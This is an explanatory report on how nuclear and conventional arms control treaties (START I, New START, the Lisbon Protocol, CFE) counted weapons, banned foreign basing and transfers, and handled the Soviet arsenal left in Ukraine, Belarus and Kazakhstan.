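
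Between the two treaties, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty did not define these warheads, so each side used its own counting rule. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia left out all bomber weapons because none were on the aircraft.

### The same force under both treaties

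Suppose the United States has submarines with a total of 20 launch tubes for a type of missile that counts as eight warheads under START I. One tube is empty, and the other 19 hold missiles with four warheads each. The United States also has ten bombers that can each carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but it keeps those missiles in storage.

| | START I | New START | Actual weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
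| Missiles and bombers | 20 + 10 = 30 | 19 + 10 = 29 | 19 + 10 = 29 |
| Missile warheads | 20 × 8 = 160 | 19 × 4 = 76 | 76 |
| Bomber weapons | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 | up to 200 in storage |
| Total warheads | 260 | 86 | up to 276 |

The New START total is about a third of the START I total for the same force. START I comes closer to the actual number only because it counts too many warheads for the missiles and too few for the bombers, and these errors offset each other. New START also counts the empty tube, but under its separate ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers.

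These figures would be the same if a submarine were visiting Scotland or the bombers were on exercise in England, because the weapons would still count toward the American total. Inspection would be harder, because New START's actual count depended on access to the missiles, and a government can promise such access only on its own territory. The INF Treaty had needed separate agreements with the host countries to secure access. The START treaties avoided the need for such agreements by banning foreign bases.

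### The ban on foreign bases

Under Article IV of New START, strategic arms "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party". START I had a similar ban. US national territory under START I included Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands, so a bomber based on Guam counted as being within national territory despite being thousands of kilometres from the mainland.

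The ban applied only to bases abroad. Submarines could still call at foreign ports, heavy bombers could go abroad temporarily with notice, and both kept their ordinary rights of passage under international law.

START I was more specific about bombers. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a party had to notify the other side if it kept bombers abroad for more than 30 days in a row, or within 48 hours if it had more than 30 abroad at once. Neither rule limited how long a bomber could stay abroad. Allowing bombers abroad let the United States use them in conventional operations against third countries. The US Department of Defense likewise concluded that New START's ban did not affect its practice of temporarily locating heavy bombers overseas.

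START I also let either side scatter its strategic forces in a crisis so that they would be harder to destroy. A side that did this could not declare the dispersal over until its heavy bombers had returned to national territory, or until it had consulted the other side about any that remained abroad. The negotiators added this rule to reassure the Soviet Union that American bombers would not stay near its borders.

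The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed about whether long visits counted as basing at Holy Loch in Scotland, where American missile submarines had operated for almost 30 years. A Soviet negotiator had complained about Holy Loch during SALT. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty*, the United States argued in the START talks that the submarines had their permanent bases at home and only operated from Holy Loch for extended periods, while the Soviet Union considered this basing.

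The Soviet view seems closer to the purpose of the ban, since a submarine that returns to the same foreign port for supplies and repairs gets much of what a base provides. The negotiators never had to choose between the two views, because the United States had decided to leave Holy Loch. Its new Ohio-class submarines did not need a support ship stationed abroad. Secretary of State James Baker told Moscow this in a letter dated 31 July 1991 and promised not to set up similar facilities. The Soviet Union promised the same. Both promises were political rather than legal, and they did not settle what "based" meant.

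The Soviet Union also wanted a right to inspect American forces abroad, but obtained only a statement that the parties did "not rule out the possibility" of inspections or visits in third countries to resolve a dispute. The treaty gave neither side a right to such inspections or visits. If the Soviet Union had suspected that American bombers were permanently based at an English airfield, it could have asked for an explanation, but the United States would not have had to admit Soviet inspectors.

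The ban was easy to accept because it required few changes. Both countries already kept their intercontinental missiles at home, and the United States was giving up its Scottish submarine base anyway. The nuclear weapons that the United States stationed abroad, such as its bombs in Europe, were outside the treaties. The START treaties therefore avoided the host question for strategic arms and left it open for shorter-range ones. The ban also depended on each party's territory staying the same, but the Soviet Union broke up within five months of signing START I, leaving strategic arms in four states.

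### Clauses against evasion through allies

A basing ban doesn't prevent a state from giving its weapons away. Between 1972 and 2010, American and Soviet or Russian negotiators tried two kinds of clause to stop states from evading limits through their allies. A *non-transfer clause* bans transfers. The broader *non-circumvention clause* forbids a state to evade the treaty through other states or by other means.

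The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, had a strict non-transfer clause. Under Article IX, each side agreed not to transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them outside its national territory. Other provisions already confined each side's own interceptors to a few specified areas, but without Article IX the United States could still have sold interceptors to West Germany, which the treaty did not bind. The clause was easy to agree on because neither side was supplying such systems to its allies.

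Britain's submarines already carried American offensive missiles. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, therefore said in April 1972 that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms, where transfers were far more complex. During SALT II, the Soviet Union proposed a non-transfer clause, and the United States rejected it.

The two sides settled on a non-circumvention clause, Article XII of SALT II, in which each promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The clause did not specify any weapons or forbidden acts, so the Soviet Union could have argued that it covered American help with British missiles or the sale of cruise missile technology to West Germany.

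The United States gave its NATO allies a narrower interpretation of Article XII of SALT II in 1979. It told them that the article only spelled out a duty that any treaty implies and added no obligations beyond the treaty's specific limits. Existing cooperation would continue, and the United States could still help allies modernise their forces. It had reassured its allies in a similar way in 1967, with its own reading of ambiguous text in the NPT. SALT II did not enter into force, so the two sides never had to test the interpretation in a formal dispute under the treaty.

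Article XVI of START I barred each party from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty, whether through written agreements or informal arrangements between governments. The First Agreed Statement, a legally binding statement attached to the treaty, barred transfers of strategic arms to third states. Neither rule applied to "patterns of cooperation" that already existed when the parties signed.

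New START combined these rules in Article XIII, which barred the parties from taking on obligations that conflicted with the treaty or transferring strategic arms to third parties, and required them to discuss any ambiguity in a joint commission. The exception again covered only patterns of cooperation that existed when the treaty was signed, on 8 April 2010.

### Britain's Trident missiles

Only the United States' pattern of cooperation with Britain qualified for the exception, and the parties recognised it in both negotiations. The Soviet Union declared that it had no such pattern and so could not start one under START I.

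The United States supplies Britain with Trident II missiles from a shared pool. Britain puts its own warheads on them and carries them in its own submarines. Britain does not own particular missiles in the pool, and one that it returns for maintenance may later go to sea in an American submarine. Under START I, the missiles that Britain had not yet deployed were to be stored and prepared at King's Bay, Georgia. Supplying the missiles without warheads also matters under the NPT, because the United States does not define a missile without a warhead as a nuclear weapon.

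It is unclear who owns the missiles in British submarines. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor describes the arrangement as a lease, but the United States told Soviet negotiators that it was a sale. If the missiles were leased, a rule based on ownership would have counted them as American. The START treaties avoided the question because they counted missiles in a party's own deployed launchers, which excluded those in British launch tubes.

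| Where a Trident II missile was | What it added to the American total |
|---|---|
| In storage at King's Bay | Nothing under the ceilings on deployed missiles and warheads |
| In an American submarine | One missile, plus its attributed warheads under START I or its actual re-entry vehicles under New START |
| In a British submarine | Nothing |

Under New START, a missile stopped counting toward the ceilings when it left its American launch tube, which could be long before Britain received it. Under START I, the tube went on counting as if the missile were still inside. A missile that went straight from storage to a British submarine never counted toward the ceilings. The transfer presumably took it off the American list of stored missiles, which were subject to rules on where they could be. START I also required the United States to notify the Soviet Union of such transfers. The Soviet Union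 had not notified the United States when it supplied SS-23s to its own allies before the INF Treaty.

The negotiators also had to decide when a missile test counted as American. In July 1990, the chief American negotiator told the Soviet side that any long-range missile launched from American soil would count as American and follow the treaty's testing rules. This prevented the United States from testing a forbidden number of re-entry vehicles at home and calling the missile British. A launch from a British submarine concerned only Britain, even if American radar tracked the missile. Britain could test any number of warheads without changing the number that START I attributed to the American Trident II. The Soviet negotiator said he was satisfied with these assurances.

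### How far the exception could stretch

Without the exception, the United States would have had to choose between START I and its existing agreement to sell Trident missiles to Britain. The British government did not take part in the negotiations, and giving up the missiles would have left its new submarines useless. The United States had said in a formal statement in December 1989 that it would accept no limits on this cooperation and that the treaty did not apply to British forces.

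In the SALT and INF talks, Moscow had failed to have British missiles counted. In START it tried instead to limit what the United States could supply. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, Soviet negotiators first wanted the exception to cover only the Trident II, and then only submarine missiles. The United States refused both limits. In its final statement, it defined the pattern of cooperation as help in maintaining Britain's independent nuclear force, with the Trident sale as the current example.

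The American reading would have allowed the United States to supply Britain with a successor to Trident, or even with heavy bombers or land-based intercontinental missiles. The exception also set no limit on numbers. But the Soviet Union had acknowledged only that the cooperation "currently" consisted of supplying Trident II missiles. American officials took this as agreement with their broad definition. The word "currently" allows for future changes, but it doesn't show that the Soviet Union accepted every kind of weapon. A sale of heavy bombers to Britain would probably have caused a dispute.

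The exception covered only a relationship that existed at signature, so the United States could not have used it to begin supplying strategic missiles to Germany or Japan. As a concession to Moscow, the American statement endorsed Britain's intention to keep its force at a minimum level. The Soviet Union warned that it might withdraw from START I if American help to Britain both circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance.

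The warning was probably more useful to Moscow than a dispute over the definition, because both conditions concerned the effect of American help rather than the type of weapon. Replacing old British missiles with similar ones would hardly have altered the balance, but a tenfold increase in the British force would have. But Moscow could only threaten to leave the whole treaty. It had no lesser remedy, such as the right it had claimed in 1972 to enlarge its own submarine fleet if America's NATO allies enlarged theirs.

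Britain's four Trident submarines have 16 launch tubes each. If those 64 tubes had counted as American, they would have taken up 4 percent of START I's ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 8 percent of New START's ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. The uncounted British force therefore became relatively more important as the limits on the two larger powers fell. This supports Moscow's complaint about leaving allies out, although 64 tubes were still too few to change the balance between the United States and Russia.

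The United States had little to gain from using the British exception to hide its own missiles. The treaties did not cap the number of submarine missiles in storage, so relabelling one as British would have freed no room under the ceilings. A stored missile also cannot be fired without a launcher, and American launch tubes counted toward the ceilings. The exception was therefore more useful for strengthening an ally than for enlarging the American force. But if British and American submarines had the same targets, Moscow had reason to care about their combined total.

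### After February 2026

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021 for five years, the longest extension that Article XIV allowed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States did not respond to Russia's offer to keep observing the central limits for another year.

That offer would not by itself have preserved the bans on foreign bases and transfers, even if the United States had accepted it. Those bans have lapsed, along with the counting rules and the British exception. The earlier treaties cannot replace them, because the ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002 and START I expired in 2009.

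New START therefore no longer prevents Russia from basing intercontinental missiles in Belarus, or the United States from permanently basing nuclear-armed heavy bombers in Britain. The Oreshnik missile's estimated range of about 3,500 kilometres was too short for New START to cover it anyway. The NPT still applies, but it bans the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them, and NATO governments hold that stationing alone transfers neither.

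The NPT also does not forbid either country to supply missiles without warheads. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that both countries have adopted, strongly discourages sales of long-range missiles, but it is voluntary. The Trident arrangement continues under agreements between the United States and the United Kingdom, whose legal force never depended on START.

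## Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after 1991

START I counted every Soviet strategic weapon toward a single owner, the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its long-range missiles and bombers were in four newly independent countries: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. These countries and the United States took three more years to bring the treaty into force.

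### The inventory in 1991

The missile and bomber numbers below come from *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, one of the American diplomats who negotiated the eventual settlement. The warhead estimates come from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 130 SS-19 (6 warheads each) and 46 SS-24 (10 each) | 104 SS-18 (up to 10 each) | 81 mobile SS-25 (1 each) |
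| Heavy bombers | 19 Tu-160 and 25 Tu-95 | About 40 Tu-95 | None |
| Strategic warheads | 1,900 | 1,410 | 100 |
| Tactical warheads | 2,275 | Uncertain | 725 |

Most of the disagreement over the number of strategic warheads in Ukraine concerns the bombers' nuclear cruise missiles. The 176 missiles in silos could carry 1,240 warheads, but the air force stored the cruise missiles separately, which makes them harder to count. A participant in the negotiations told a 2008 workshop that there were 672. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017), which draws on Ukrainian and American archives and interviews, gives 1,068. START I counted eight warheads per bomber, so Ukraine's 44 bombers counted as 352.

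The START I treaty did not cover tactical weapons, and estimates for those in Ukraine vary even more. Pifer gives about 2,500, Sinovets and Budjeryn give 2,883, and others give as many as 4,000. The Soviet military had begun moving these weapons to Russia in September 1991, so some of the difference may come from counting on different dates.

Under START I's rules, the missiles and bombers in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan counted as about 3,000 warheads, nearly 30 percent of the total the Soviet Union had declared in 1990.

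### Why the owner-based rule no longer worked

The simplest solution was to count all the weapons as Russia's. In January 1992 the American diplomat Reginald Bartholomew offered the four governments this option. The United States would sign a protocol with Russia alone, and Russia would make its own arrangements with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia preferred this option, but it would have left Russia with about 445 missiles and bombers abroad, so the parties would have had to rewrite START I's ban on foreign bases or exempt these weapons from it.

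Negotiators considered treating Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as "basing countries", according to the US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*. The INF Treaty had given Belgium and West Germany a similar role. The three new states objected that this did not properly recognise their independence. Belgium was an established state when it agreed to host American missiles, whereas Ukraine had inherited its missiles along with its territory and was still trying to get Moscow to treat it as an equal.

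Counting the weapons toward their hosts would have given Ukraine, on paper, more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined, even though Ukraine was not one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. American officials worried that even making the three republics parties to START I might imply that they owned and controlled the weapons.

A rule based on control would have assigned the weapons to Moscow, though not to Russia alone. On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. That month the former republics put the strategic forces under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association they had just formed. Yeltsin was to decide on nuclear use only in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, who had a special telephone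 line to the joint commander. The Kazakh president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told the French foreign minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had signed a decree letting him act without their agreement in an emergency. The CIS was never a party to START I. When the joint command proved unworkable, Russia set out to gather all the warheads on its own territory.

### Ownership, custody and launch authority in Ukraine

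| Role | Who held it in 1992–93 |
|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Disputed between Russia and Ukraine |
| Custody of stored warheads | Ukrainian troops |
| Administrative control of the strategic forces | Ukraine's defence ministry, from April 1992 |
| Ability to launch | Moscow, subject to a Ukrainian veto of uncertain strength |

Ukraine took over the troops before it formally claimed the weapons. On 5 April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk issued a decree claiming "administrative" control over the strategic forces in Ukraine, and the defence ministry set up a centre to oversee every aspect of those forces except command. Soviet officers and soldiers could swear an oath to Ukraine, leave the service or go to Russia. Those who stayed operated and maintained the missiles from day to day, while the Russian rocket forces provided them with some operational planning.

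Until the autumn of 1993, American officials assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the bunkers that held spare missile warheads and the charges for cruise missiles, with Ukrainians forming an outer ring. Ukrainian officials then mentioned offhand that the only Russian military personnel in Ukraine belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, which meant that no Russian soldiers guarded the bunkers. Russian officials confirmed this and did not seem very worried. Russian commanders had served with the Ukrainian officers in the Soviet rocket forces and trusted them, but had still removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers.

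NATO's legal case for nuclear sharing depends on the owner keeping custody of its weapons in peacetime. Custody of the Soviet weapons on Ukrainian territory passed to Ukraine without anyone delivering them, because their guards swore loyalty to the new state.

Accounts differ on who could launch the missiles. Both governments said that launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and from President Kravchuk, who once showed an envelope at a meeting and said it held his codes. Sinovets and Budjeryn describe a weaker arrangement, set up in 1992, in which Kravchuk exchanged codes with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine, and relied on him to consult the president if Moscow ordered a launch. They found no sign of a device that would have stopped the launch if Mikhtyuk had not consulted him. Kravchuk had wanted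 a "blocking button", but in April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian maker of missile guidance systems, confirmed that it could not be added without Russia's cooperation.

In the American view, even a working veto would not have given Ukraine control of the weapons. The US commentary states that Russia's duty to seek another government's agreement before using nuclear weapons did not give that government "control" of them under the NPT. The United States had used the same narrow definition of control to defend NATO's nuclear sharing.

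### What Russia, Ukraine and the United States wanted

Russia insisted that the warheads had never belonged to Ukraine, but it came to accept that the missiles, silos and bombers were in practice Ukrainian property. This division suited Moscow because Ukraine would have to pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. The division also gave Ukraine some recognition as an heir to the Soviet Union and a say in what happened to the missiles and bombers.

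Ukraine's parliament had declared in July 1990 that the republic would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote this pledge, also thought that Ukraine could not be fully independent while its missiles were tied to Russia's command system. Ukrainian attitudes hardened in early 1992, when Russian politicians questioned Ukraine's right to Crimea and both countries claimed the Black Sea Fleet. In a memorandum that December, the foreign ministry argued that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had equal rights as Soviet successors to become nuclear states, although Ukraine still intended to disarm.

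Ukrainian politicians meant different things by ownership. Kravchuk and the foreign ministry argued that it entitled Ukraine to security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister and leader of a parliamentary group on the treaties, held that Ukraine was already a nuclear state in fact and in law, though temporarily. Many deputies also asked how Ukraine could promise to eliminate weapons it did not own. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons but renounced their use.

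Russian diplomats answered that a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and that the treaty had no category for a temporary nuclear power. At an event described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Budjeryn called Ukraine "born nuclear", a case that did not fit the treaty's categories. Article II arguably leaves some room for Ukraine's claim, since it forbids states to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons but does not mention inheriting them. However, keeping inherited weapons indefinitely would have defeated the article's purpose.

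The US government wanted Russia to be the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor. Some officials in President George H. W. Bush's administration had seen a Ukrainian arsenal as useful protection against a resurgent Russia. Secretary of State James Baker thought that nuclear rivalry between Moscow and its neighbours would be worse, and nobody in the government challenged him. American officials tended to agree with Russia about the warheads but tried to avoid the question of who owned them. They accepted that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium inside, so it could be paid for the material without being recognised as the warheads' owner.

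### The Lisbon Protocol

The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol to START I in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Under the US State Department's text, *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol*, the four former Soviet states jointly took on the Soviet Union's obligations. The parties would read START I's references to the Soviet Union as references to these four states, and the Soviet "national territory" as their combined territory.

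Under the second definition, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan was on the successors' national territory, so the ban on basing weapons abroad did not apply, whoever owned the missile. For the same reason, Belarus could send its SS-25s to Russia without breaking the ban on transfers to third states.

START I's ceilings applied to the combined forces of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and no state had a quota of its own. American inspectors could carry out a total of ten missile warhead inspections a year, in any of the four states. The four had to decide among themselves how to make the reductions and share the costs.

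This let the parties count the weapons without deciding who owned them. A missile counted the same in Ukraine as in Russia, and it came off the total when its silo was destroyed, whoever owned it. The protocol named the four republics as successors only "in connection with the Treaty". According to the US commentary, the negotiators chose these words to avoid prejudging how the republics would divide Soviet property.

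The joint total did not by itself require any particular state to disarm. NonPro Archive's *Pages 155-160 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), a summary of a British defence file, points out that START I did not specify where the cuts should fall. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan therefore made two further commitments. In Article V of the protocol, they promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters to Bush, which the United States regarded as legally binding, their leaders promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within START I's seven-year reduction period. The three had insisted on letters because a protocol clause that disarmed them but not Russia would have looked unequal.

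In its letter, Belarus made its promise conditional on Russia being ready to receive the weapons. In his, Kravchuk asserted Ukraine's right to control the "non-use" of the weapons on its territory and asked for international supervision to prevent anyone from reusing the warhead components.

Destroying the missile silos in Ukraine and Kazakhstan would reduce the joint total by 2,280 warheads, more than half of the cut START I required. Moving the mobile missiles from Belarus to Russia would not change the total.

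The lack of national quotas caused trouble in November 1993, when the Rada ratified START I but rejected Article V of the protocol and maintained that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads. These percentages match the cuts that START I required of the Soviet Union as a whole, from 2,500 missiles and bombers to 1,600 and from 10,271 warheads to 6,000. Under that interpretation, Ukraine would have kept about 1,100 of its 1,900 strategic warheads. It is natural to read a joint ceiling as requiring proportional cuts, and only Article V and Kravchuk's letter ruled that reading out.

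### The Trilateral Statement

The tactical weapons had left Ukraine by the time of the Rada's vote. Kravchuk had halted their removal in early 1992, complaining that he could not tell whether Russia was dismantling them. The transfers resumed in April after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling, and in early May Kravchuk's government announced that all but those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet were gone.

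The strategic warheads took longer. Russia had ratified START I in late 1992 but refused to bring it into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT. In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a deal at Massandra in Crimea, under which Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost at once. A Ukrainian adviser had struck the word "all" from a commitment to transfer all the weapons, and the two sides still dispute whether he did so before or after they finalised the text. The United States then took a more direct part in the talks.

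Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them under Ukrainian observation. Russia would dilute the warheads' highly enriched uranium into low-enriched uranium and return an equivalent amount to Ukraine as fuel for its power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and promised Ukraine at least $175 million toward dismantling costs.

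The presidents put two further promises into private letters. Kravchuk agreed to finish the transfers by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want the Rada to see because it was much earlier than START I required. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads that had already left Ukraine, a promise Moscow wanted to keep quiet in case other former republics asked for the same. Within weeks, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt as compensation.

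The payments did not depend on who had owned the warheads, so Russia could treat the payments as compensation for material, and Ukraine could treat them as the price of its property.

### The Budapest Memorandum and the removals

In February 1994 the Rada ratified START I again, by 260 votes to 3 and without the earlier conditions. It approved NPT membership on 16 November, but its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. American and British lawyers were willing to accept this as ambiguous, but Russia was not. Nobody expected the Rada to vote again, so American officials suggested that Ukraine's new president, Leonid Kuchma, hand over the resolution with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. Officials finished the wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine joined the NPT with a resolution that still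 claimed ownership, and START I entered into force the same day.

At the ceremony, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect its independence and borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. They also promised to seek UN Security Council help for Ukraine if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about their commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. Most of the text repeated commitments they had already made, and American lawyers worded it to be politically rather than legally binding. The lawyers also insisted on the English word "assurances" instead of "guarantees", though Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both.

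Russia broke the promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In December 2025, on the memorandum's 31st anniversary, Ukraine's foreign minister said his country would not again accept "empty pledges" in a peace settlement, Polskie Radio reported.

The warhead transfers went smoothly. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994, and the last two trains departed on 31 May 1996, a day before the secret deadline. *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in 1995 and Belarus in 1996. But START I counted launchers, so an empty silo counted until it was destroyed. Ukraine was listed with START I launchers until October 2001, more than five years after its last warhead had left.

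### Could Ukraine have kept a usable arsenal?

Since 2014, many Ukrainians have come to see giving up the weapons as a mistake. A common reply is that Ukraine never had a usable arsenal. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1900 Nuclear Warheads*, for instance, points out that the launch codes were in Moscow and puts the cost of upkeep at more than $1 billion a year. The League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* argues that newly found archival records contradict the claim that Ukraine lacked the technical means. In a talk on her book, summarised in VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn called keeping the weapons a real but high-risk option.

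The launch codes were probably not a permanent obstacle. Studies from 1993 estimated that Ukraine could have gained control over launches in 6 to 18 months. Ukraine had designed and built the SS-24 missile. The Ukrainian firm Khartron had made guidance systems for another missile, and a different Ukrainian firm had made the devices that blocked unauthorised launches.

The missiles were poorly suited to deterring Russia, however. According to Bruce Blair, an American nuclear command expert cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn, the SS-24 had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The SS-19 could have hit Moscow, since the Soviet Union had tested it at ranges of about 1,000 kilometres. But Russia had built it, its fuel was highly toxic, and its service life was due to end in 1998.

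Blair thought the bombers had the weakest safeguards. Their cruise missiles were in storage under Ukrainian guard, and he dismissed the missiles' electronic locks as "gimmicks designed to buy time". But according to Pifer, the Russians had removed the firing devices from these warheads, among others. Ukraine would have had to make replacements first, so using these weapons would have been harder than Blair suggests.

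Maintaining the weapons would have been harder than taking control of them. Ukraine had no plant to enrich uranium or make warheads and no test site. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and the tritium that boosted their explosive power decayed sooner. In 1993 the Ukrainian space agency estimated that a new SS-24 guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry put the later cost of reprocessing material from expired warheads at $400 million to $500 million a year. Ukraine's economy was collapsing. Its nuclear power stations supplied about 30 percent of its energy and relied on Russian fuel, which Moscow could have cut off.

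On this evidence, Ukraine could probably have made some of the weapons usable by the mid-1990s if Russia had not intervened during the months this took. But it could not have kept them for long without building a new industry. Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea started with less and succeeded despite poverty and sanctions. However, Ukraine's warheads were made in Russia, which was demanding them back, and those three countries faced no such demand.

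The two scholars attribute Ukraine's choice mainly to a lack of "deterrence thinking", meaning that its leaders did not see the weapons as a way to keep Russia from attacking. Pifer gives more weight to cost. He says that soon after independence, officers of the missile army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials reviewing what an independent force would require, and concluded that the technical problems would be daunting. Some Rada deputies did know the argument for deterrence. In 1993 the American scholar John Mearsheimer published an article urging Ukraine to keep a nuclear force. An NGO gave deputies a translation along with a rebuttal, and the next day they asked for 70 more copies of the article and none of the rebuttal.

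A joint force with Russia would have avoided most of the technical problems. As late as 1994, according to the former chief of Ukraine's general staff, Russia's deputy defence minister offered to leave the strategic forces in Ukraine under Russian operational control. Ukraine would have administered the troops and been able to block a launch, making it a host state much like those in NATO. Some Ukrainian generals liked the idea, but the foreign ministry stopped the plan because it would have required a close alliance with the country Ukraine most feared.

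## Stationed forces under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The INF Treaty needed separate agreements for inspections in host countries, and the START treaties largely avoided the problem by keeping strategic arms on their owners' territory. Neither approach would have worked for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The United States had no territory in the treaty area, so all 5,904 tanks it had there in November 1990 were in other countries. The negotiators therefore put owners and hosts under the same treaty, which had 22 parties from NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

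### What the 1990 treaty counted

Under Article III, every battle tank, armoured combat vehicle, artillery piece, combat aircraft and attack helicopter between the Atlantic and the Urals counts unless it falls under one of the listed exceptions, which do not include being on foreign soil. According to the US government commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a state that claims an exception has to prove it.

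Article IV limits the equipment of each alliance. Article VI limits any single state to about a third of the two alliances' combined total. Article VII also requires each state to stay within a national maximum agreed with its own allies. The table takes the alliance and single-state limits from the treaty. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists the national maximums.

| Category | Each alliance | Any one state | US maximum | German maximum |
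|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 4,006 | 4,166 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,372 | 3,446 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 2,492 | 2,705 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 784 | 900 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 518 | 306 |

The single-state limit mattered only for the Soviet Union, because no other country came close to a third of the total. In a binding agreement of 3 November 1990, the Warsaw Pact allotted the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks, slightly below that limit. NATO divided its allowance of 20,000 tanks by an agreement in principle and left 858 unassigned.

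A state could raise its maximum with 90 days' notice. But if the increase would break an alliance limit, another member of the same alliance had to lower its own maximum first. States could therefore transfer quotas within an alliance but not from one alliance to the other.

The treaty also divided the area into zones, so that neither alliance could concentrate its ground forces near the other. Each zone contains the smaller ones, as the treaty text on NTI's website sets out:

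| Zone | NATO territory | Warsaw Pact territory | Active tanks per alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 |
| Second | Adds Denmark, France, Italy, Britain | Adds the Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev military districts | 10,300 |
| Third | Adds Spain, Portugal | Adds the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 |
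| Whole area | Adds Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey | Adds Bulgaria, Romania and the other Soviet districts | 16,500 |

Tanks in a smaller zone also count toward the limit for any larger zone that contains it, so an alliance with 7,500 active tanks in the central zone can have only 2,800 more in the rest of the second zone. The countries and districts in the last row form the "flank", which has its own limit of 4,700 active tanks per alliance.

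Each alliance could keep another 3,500 tanks in permanent storage. A storage site needed a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. The owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out, except for small numbers under repair. A stored tank therefore could not join a surprise attack, which the treaty was mainly meant to prevent.

### An American tank in Germany

An American tank in an active unit in Bavaria counts against the American maximum of 4,006 tanks and NATO's limit of 20,000. It also counts against NATO's limit of 7,500 active tanks in the central zone and against the limit for each of the larger zones. It does not count against Germany's maximum of 4,166.

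Germany thus had no ceiling of its own for foreign tanks. NATO's limit of 7,500 tanks in active units in the central zone partly made up for this. The American and German maximums add up to 8,172 tanks, so the two countries could not have kept all of them in active units in Germany. But NATO decided how to distribute the 7,500 within the zone and could have put them all in Germany. Strait and Sicherman (2008), in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, expected separate limits on forces based in foreign countries. They wrote the study before the treaty was signed, despite its catalogue date, and the final treaty has no such limits.

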